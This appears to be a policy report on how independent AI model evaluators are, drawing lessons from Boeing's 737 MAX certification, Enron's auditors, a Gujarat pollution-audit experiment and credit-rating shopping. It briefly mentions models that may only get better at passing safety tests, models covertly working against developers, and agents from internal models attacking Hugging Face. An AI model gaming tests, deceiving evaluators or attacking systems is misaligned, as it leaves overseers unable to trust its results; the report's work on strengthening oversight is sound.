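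The firm's expertise is a particularly strong argument for relying on its own evaluations because the science is immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing safety tests. An outside examiner therefore can't rely on a standard checklist, and the people who trained the model may be best placed to recognize when a good score is misleading.

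In-house testers also work alongside the people who can change the model. If Firm A's tester finds the fault halfway through training, the repair may cost far less than $60 million and may not delay the release. If an outsider finds the same fault a week before launch, the executives must decide whether to make a much more expensive repair.

Executives also need accurate results to avoid accidents that would hurt the firm. That reason is weaker when the harm would fall mostly on others, and the experiments with auditors suggest that wanting an accurate answer doesn't guarantee one. In-house tests are probably better at helping a firm find and fix problems than at convincing outsiders that it has done so.

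### Who can overrule the testers?

A tester's finding matters only if someone with power over the release accepts it. The companies' safety frameworks give some idea of who that is. The companies revise them often, so the table gives the date of each version, and newer ones may exist.

| Firm and version | Who receives serious results | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, February 2025 | Internal safety and compliance councils | Those councils approve the response |
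| Microsoft, February 2025 | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The same executives or delegates |
| Amazon, February 2025 | The senior vice president over the model's developers, the chief security officer and lawyers | Senior leadership |
| SpaceX (xAI), August 2025 | "Risk owners," whom xAI planned to appoint | No named person or body |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
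| Anthropic, May 2025 | The Responsible Scaling Officer | That officer and the chief executive, who inform the board and the company's trust |

None of these frameworks lets the testers themselves stop a release. At Amazon, one of the people who receive bad results runs the team that built the model. In 2024, Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a large stake in the company, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has the clearest route for overruling management, through its board's Safety and Security Committee, but the committee can act only on the information it receives, and the India test of GPT-4 shows how easily a board can miss something.

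The frameworks also don't set rules for testers' pay or promotion, so the testers' ordinary managers presumably decide both, and they can affect a tester's career whether or not the company is integrated. Integration may slightly reduce the financial pressure from shares, which employees of these companies often receive. The value of a Google tester's shares depends on advertising, cloud services and much else besides Gemini, while the value of an Anthropic tester's shares depends almost entirely on Claude.

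A board member or regulator would learn more from asking four questions than from reading the frameworks. Who signs the testers' performance reviews? Does anyone in their reporting chain have a release target? Can the testers take a finding to the board without permission? How often has an executive released a model against the testers' advice?

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when a manufacturer's staff do safety checks on the public's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new American airliner design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it lets some manufacturers choose employees to do many of the checks for it. Boeing has had this authority, called an Organization Designation Authorization, since 2009. During the 737 MAX program, it had about 1,500 such employees, overseen by an FAA office with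 fewer than 50 people. The Boeing employees acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

Boeing submitted plans showing how each part of the aircraft would meet the rules, and the FAA decided which plans to review itself and which to leave to Boeing's authorized employees. The FAA delegated more of the plans as it grew more comfortable with the design. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

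One of the new features was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

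In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee described some of the warnings that had not reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the session but didn't tell the agency, and no rule clearly required them to.

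In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS. Calling it a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorized employee agreed. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

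In Boeing's own 2016 survey of its authorized employees, 39% of those who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor, so FAA oversight was not a complete protection. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

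Congress kept the delegation system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and assign FAA advisers to them.
- These employees can contact the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work risk civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
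- The FAA can't delegate findings on certain critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers' employees gained whistleblower protection.

The Act required an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024, more than three years after the reform. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized the management of its authorized employees, which left fewer opportunities for interference. It also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that help decide whom to furlough.

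Boeing's authorized employees had a formal duty to a regulator that could take back the work it had delegated, whereas an AI developer's testers usually answer only to their employer. No American agency has to approve a model before it goes on sale. Boeing also shows that a firm can suppress a warning even when it has much to lose from an accident. The 737 MAX crisis cost it tens of billions of dollars, far more than it could have saved on pilot training.

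### Letting outsiders in

Outside assessors could correct some of these weaknesses if they see what employees see and don't depend on the firm for their jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting assessors choose their own measures instead of just checking the ones the company prefers. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outsiders "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promises but warns that embedded assessors might achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

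Anthropic moved first, announcing in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

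OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behavior such as deception, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models.

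| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Agreed scope, for six people over four months | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Internals of models, through Goodfire's own platform |
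| Company veto | No | Not over unfavorable findings as such | No general veto announced | Bars results on internal-only models | Unconfirmed |
| Redaction | Yes, of nonpublic information | Yes, of confidential information | Yes, of confidential information | Yes, of nonpublic information | Yes, of confidential information |
| Delay | Unconfirmed | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one, and sees the report first | OpenAI can ask for one |
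| Payment | METR lives on donations | Unconfirmed | METR lives on donations | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Unconfirmed |
| Right to publish | Yes | Two reports, with limits on using staff conversations | Yes | Yes, on released models | Yes, as the work progresses |

The unconfirmed entries, especially payment, are worth asking about before relying on a report. An evaluator can also depend on a company in other ways. METR receives access and computing credits from AI companies and couldn't do this work without their cooperation.

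OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

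### What redactions and delays do in practice

METR's work at Anthropic provides the first real evidence of what these terms mean. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and describe which conclusions depended on that evidence.

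This arrangement keeps readers from thinking the public evidence is complete, but they still have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would help rivals. But a firm could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and only the assessors would know. Still, METR did publish its disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, so the company did not use its powers to suppress every inconvenient conclusion.

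Review terms can also improve quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers can't learn much from the unused veto, because nobody outside would have seen a blocked review.

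Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results, a restriction that could matter more than any redaction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal models. If Transluce found a similar danger in another unreleased model, it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive an unredacted report, but it couldn't tell the public. The committee might well act on the warning, so the restriction may hinder public reporting more than it hinders fixing the danger.

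Delays are easier to justify, especially for security flaws that an attacker could use before the company repairs them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out in September include giving the company time to fix a finding before publication. But a delay with no fixed limit could last until the model has been on sale for months. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which a six-week pilot can't provide.

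### How independent are the assessors?

An unpaid assessor can still be close to the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw.

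These ties are a weakness, and the research on moral seduction suggests that METR's staff might not notice their effect. But METR disclosed the ties itself, and its later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave independent assessors who are easy to mislead.

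Goodfire's position is less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The work may still be very useful for fixing problems, but readers shouldn't treat it as an independent verdict.

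OpenAI and Anthropic aren't integrated firms, so neither program shows how well an assessor could work inside one. At Google, an assessor with full access to DeepMind might still know nothing about faults that cloud customers or the military had reported. An agreement with Google would need to cover complaints and incident records from its other businesses, and some of the military records would be classified.

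### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, about a month after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

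The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about sharing them, and an employee can break such a rule while trying to help an assessor. Outsiders haven't seen the messages or the investigation's findings, so they can't judge whether the punishment fit the conduct. But whoever was right, some employees will say less to METR if they believe they could be fired for speaking too freely.

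The terms OpenAI announced five weeks later give employees clearer rules but also more supervision. Apollo Research can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An approved list might reassure the people on it that they are allowed to speak, but it does little to help an employee whose concern is one their manager would prefer to keep quiet. That employee may know more than anyone on the list.

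The law may not help either, because the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't cover disclosures to a private assessor. An OpenAI employee might therefore have more legal protection when reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general than to an assessor OpenAI had invited in.

Some of the assessors have rights that could expose the problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's agreement lets it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, and report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something an employee said. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. Readers of the first reports, due in 2027 if the pilots keep to schedule, should look for how many employees the assessors asked to interview, how many they met, and whether anyone from OpenAI was in the room.

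## What rules on company auditors achieved

Embedded assessors at AI companies have barely started work, but outside auditors have examined companies' accounts for more than a century. Their record shows what happens when a firm pays its own examiner and what lawmakers can do about it.

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The auditor tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks, and questions management's estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion because they can't see the books. But the company pays for the audit, and it can hire another auditor the next year if it dislikes the opinion.

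Auditors have a good reason to resist this pressure, because nobody wants an audit opinion from a firm known for approving false accounts. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had the same reason and still approved Enron's accounts.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Andersen was one of the five largest US accounting firms, and Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was one of its biggest clients. Enron hid debts and losses in partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, such as consulting and tax advice.

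According to Fox News (2015), Andersen staff met in February 2001 to discuss Fastow's conflicts of interest at Enron, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided that Andersen could manage the risks. In August Andersen officials learned that an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, had serious concerns about the partnerships. Enron went bankrupt that December. The business magazine CFO reported that Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that the fees had made the firm less vigilant.

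Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen gave up its US accounting licenses. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the damage to Andersen's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, so Andersen as a whole did not need the money. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and to David Duncan, the partner who led the audit. A firm's other income does little to protect an audit if the people making the judgments depend on one client.

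The Congressional Research Service (2002) raised the important question of whether extensive consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. Consulting can't have been the only pressure, because Andersen would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect without it.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

Congress responded in July 2002 with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. Its main rules on auditors deal with different threats to their independence.

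| Rule | Threat it answers | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An auditor can't sell a client certain side services, including bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations, internal auditing and legal services | The auditor goes easy on a client to keep selling to it, or has to check its own work | Tax advice and other services stay legal if the client's audit committee approves them |
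| The lead and reviewing partners must leave an audit after five years | Partners grow too close to a client | The audit firm can stay indefinitely |
| A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officer worked on that audit for the firm within the past year | Auditors hope for a job with the client, or hesitate to challenge a former colleague | Anyone can move after a year |
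| A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Managers dismiss an auditor who objects to their accounts | The company still pays |
| A public board inspects audit firms and can punish them | Nobody outside the firm checks the auditor's work | The board sees only a sample of audits |

The SEC (2003) wrote the detailed rules and extended rotation to some other partners, who can stay for up to seven years.

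The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, has five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be current or former certified accountants. Public companies fund it through a levy based on their market value, so it doesn't depend on fees that an audit firm could withhold. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget.

Several of these rules would have changed little at Enron. The company already had an audit committee, and exhibits from a U.S. Senate hearing show that Andersen gave it lists of "high priority" financial reporting risks in 1999 and 2000. Duncan had led the audit only since 1997, so the five-year limit would not have removed him before the collapse. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen auditor, but he had left the firm about a decade earlier. The ban on side services would have made more difference,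 and inspections of Andersen's files might have too.

The ban also applies client by client, so an audit firm can't design financial software for a company it audits but can do so for anyone else. The four largest remaining firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, all have big consulting businesses. In 2023 EY dropped a plan to split off its consulting business, partly because the audit and consulting sides disagreed over which should keep the tax experts. Under a similar rule for AI, an integrated firm could keep all its roles as long as it didn't evaluate its own cloud tenants.

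Congress considered making companies change audit firms regularly, but only ordered a study of the idea. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years.

### Do side services make audits worse?

Researchers can rarely see whether an audit was good, so they look for signs in the accounts. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, used fees that companies had recently begun to disclose. It found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to match or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also had larger discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and not on cash received. Both findings can mean that managers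 have manipulated the figures and the auditor has let them.

Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew challenged this result in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (2003). Companies doing unusually well or badly tend to have unusual accruals whether or not their auditors also sell them other services. After adjusting for performance, the three found no systematic evidence that nonaudit services had compromised auditors' independence.

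Another test is whether auditors of companies close to failure issue a going-concern warning, a public statement of doubt that the company will survive. An auditor who wants to please the client might leave it out. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from side services were no less likely to give this warning. They suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

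Some non-audit services may even improve audits. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (2004), William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz compared companies that had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because an auditor who handles a company's taxes learns where its accounts are likely to be wrong. Fees for financial software design and internal auditing, which Congress had banned auditors from selling to companies they audit, had no significant link with corrections. Higher fees for unspecified other services were associated with more corrections.

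W. Robert Knechel, Divesh Sharma and Vineeta Sharma found in *Non-Audit Services and Knowledge Spillovers* (2012) that auditors in New Zealand finished sooner when they also sold the client other services. This fits the idea that they already knew the client's business, but they could also have finished sooner because they were less careful.

An auditor could be more eager to please a client that might buy more services later, so fees already earned may be the wrong thing to measure. Monika Causholli, Dennis Chambers and Jeff Payne tested this in *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014). They found signs of weaker audits before Sarbanes-Oxley at clients that went on to buy more nonaudit services, but did not find the same pattern after the law.

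In all these studies, the companies chose which services to buy. A company in trouble may need more advice and also have worse accounts, whatever its auditor does, so the studies can't show how side services affect audits. But they give little support to the view that every side service corrupts an audit. An auditor's hope of future sales looks more worrying than the size of its current bill.

Partner rotation has a weak record too. Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz studied it using the PCAOB's data in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021). On average, they found no decline in audit quality during a partner's term and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh look.

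### What inspectors still find

The evidence for inspection is stronger. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection more often gave going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

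The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the results don't represent all audits. The most serious finding, a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts may still have been correct.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
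| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected audits by the four largest firms with a Part I.A deficiency | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, and the 2025 figure comes from its *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The second article gives much worse rates for the next two firms, 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). More than 20 years after the reform, inspectors still find many audits based on too little evidence.

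The fall to 8% may be too good to be true. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the earlier trend pointed to about 17%. It also notes that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but has said nothing about what caused this one.

The results came from a mostly new board and inspection program, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The board's chair left in July 2025 at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman. The board survived an attempt to abolish it, then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that the board's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and its fines halved to about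 $17.6 million.

None of this proves that the inspectors became lenient. The large firms had already improved in 2024, and each firm's rate depends on few audits (PwC's 9% was 6 out of 64). In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, credits the firms with meaningful progress but warns against treating the findings as a full measure of a firm's quality. Still, better audits and gentler inspections would both lower the rates, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

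Audit firms can also cheat on inspections if they know in advance which audits will be reviewed. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, and some of its partners then revised the paperwork for those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating on training exams.

### The pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

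Under Sarbanes-Oxley, audited companies still pay their auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when this payment arrangement changes.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the water and air. No audit firm could work for a plant more than three years in a row, a stricter limit than Congress or the EU adopted, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably never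 took all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
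- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

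Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

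The average fall in pollution depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Plants far above the limit cleaned up, but those slightly above it mostly did not.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator disconnected a plant's utilities or threatened to close it in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest report of pollution slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to bring either penalty.

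### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they thought some would fail alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would get more work even if they were paid from a central pool. If the fee stayed too low, an honest auditor couldn't afford to take the samples. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

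When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. The extra income can't explain the results on its own, because audit firms working under both systems had it whichever plant they were visiting.

The experiment also didn't test a levy on the plants, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. They estimated tentatively that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the effect might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

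A blogger on Indian public policy, gulzar05 (2015), objected that the trial compared the reform with a "very bad" baseline, since anyone could have predicted that independent auditors would do better than ones chosen and paid by the polluter. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, since being hired by the company made much less difference in Moore and colleagues' experiment with professional auditors. But many people in 2009 might also have expected the existing bans and rotation rules to work, and those rules had not worked.

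Gujarat approved the reform in 2012 and implemented it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs. Software now assigns auditors randomly, so neither they nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also use random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticizes the national rules for letting a government official's findings override the auditor's and for not requiring anyone to publish the audit reports.

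### What carries over to AI testing

The most useful result from Gujarat is that the same audit firms behaved differently when the plant no longer chose and paid them. This effect isn't specific to pollution, so it is a reason to consider who can replace a tester as well as the tester's reputation. But changing who chooses and pays evaluators would probably help less in AI, where outside evaluators mostly do real tests and have subtler reasons to be lenient.

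Back-checks would be harder for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. Two competent teams sampling the same chimney within days should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit on pollution, whereas teams testing an AI model with different tools may get very different scores. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a back-check, both teams might settle on the same weak method. Narrower claims, such as how many runs failed or whether a model's summary matches its log, would be easier to check.

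Accountants also have settled standards for most of their work. AI evaluators mostly judge unclear cases, the kind in which Moore and colleagues found bias, so they may need more protection from conflicts of interest than accountants do.

This protection is harder to provide in frontier AI because there are few developers and few evaluators. A large accounting firm has hundreds of clients and can afford to lose one. A paid evaluator that earned equal amounts from five frontier developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Rotation is difficult when few groups have the necessary skills, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An assessor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about a client. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may guard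 their reputations more carefully, but that recent US history shows concern for reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

Side services are already becoming an issue in AI. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Accenture, which was once part of Andersen's worldwide organization, also helps businesses adopt Claude. That work may help Accenture understand the model better, but Accenture could lose consulting business if an evaluation discouraged customers. The research on auditors suggests considering both what an evaluator earns now and how much more it hopes to sell.

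Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, which is broader than the Sarbanes-Oxley rule. Lamoreaux's results support inspecting the evaluators. The PCAOB's recent history is a reason to protect the inspectors' budget and to have them explain any sudden improvement.

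Better reports may also do little if nobody acts on them. Even though Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, only the plants most likely to face such penalties reduced their pollution. If an honest evaluator reported the fault in Firm A's model, the executives could still release the model.

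## What the credit rating record shows

A company normally has one publicly named auditor, but if it wants a credit rating, it can ask several agencies what rating they would give and choose which one to publish. AI developers have a similar choice, since they decide which outside evaluators to let in. Researchers can also check decades of credit ratings against whether borrowers repaid their debts.

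### How borrowers came to pay for their ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default (miss a payment on its debt). The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers already in default. Debt rated BBB- or better is "investment grade," and anything lower is "junk." Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business.

Regulators and investment funds have built ratings into their rules. Some pension and money market funds can hold only investment-grade debt, and insurers must keep more capital in reserve against low-rated debt. A better rating therefore brings an issuer (the company or public body selling the debt) more buyers and a lower interest rate.

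The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was making it easy for subscribers to share ratings with people who hadn't paid (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). In early 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. A $500 million bond could bring in up to $212,500, plus smaller yearly fees.

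When issuers pay for credit ratings, anyone can see the ratings for free, and issuers can show the agency private information that it wouldn't otherwise consider. But the agency's customers are then the issuers, who want high ratings even when investors would be better served by accurate, lower ones.

### Choosing the kindest honest opinion

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers that see several ratings and disclose only the most favorable. This selection makes published ratings too high on average, even though each agency's ratings are unbiased.

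Suppose the true chance that a bond defaults is 4%. Each agency is equally likely to estimate 3%, 4% or 5% for a simple bond, and 2%, 4% or 6% for a complicated one. The issuer publishes the lowest estimate it receives.

| Agencies consulted | Average published estimate, simple bond | Average published estimate, complicated bond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Two | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| Three | 3.3% | 2.7% |

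The bias grows with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree. Investors could correct for it if they knew how many opinions the issuer had collected, but they usually don't know this. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on."

Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds have difficulty shopping for ratings. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all such bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and they can work from published accounts. Shopping is much easier with structured products, which pool many loans, such as mortgages, and sell claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the loans are risky. Only the issuer has full data on the pool, so it can prevent an agency from rating the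 product if it withholds the data.

### When inflating a rating pays

Agencies may also bias their ratings. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) work out when this would be profitable in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the rest are bad and default with probability *d*. The agency announces its fee, *f*, then runs a test that correctly identifies whether an investment is good or bad with probability *e*. It shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published.

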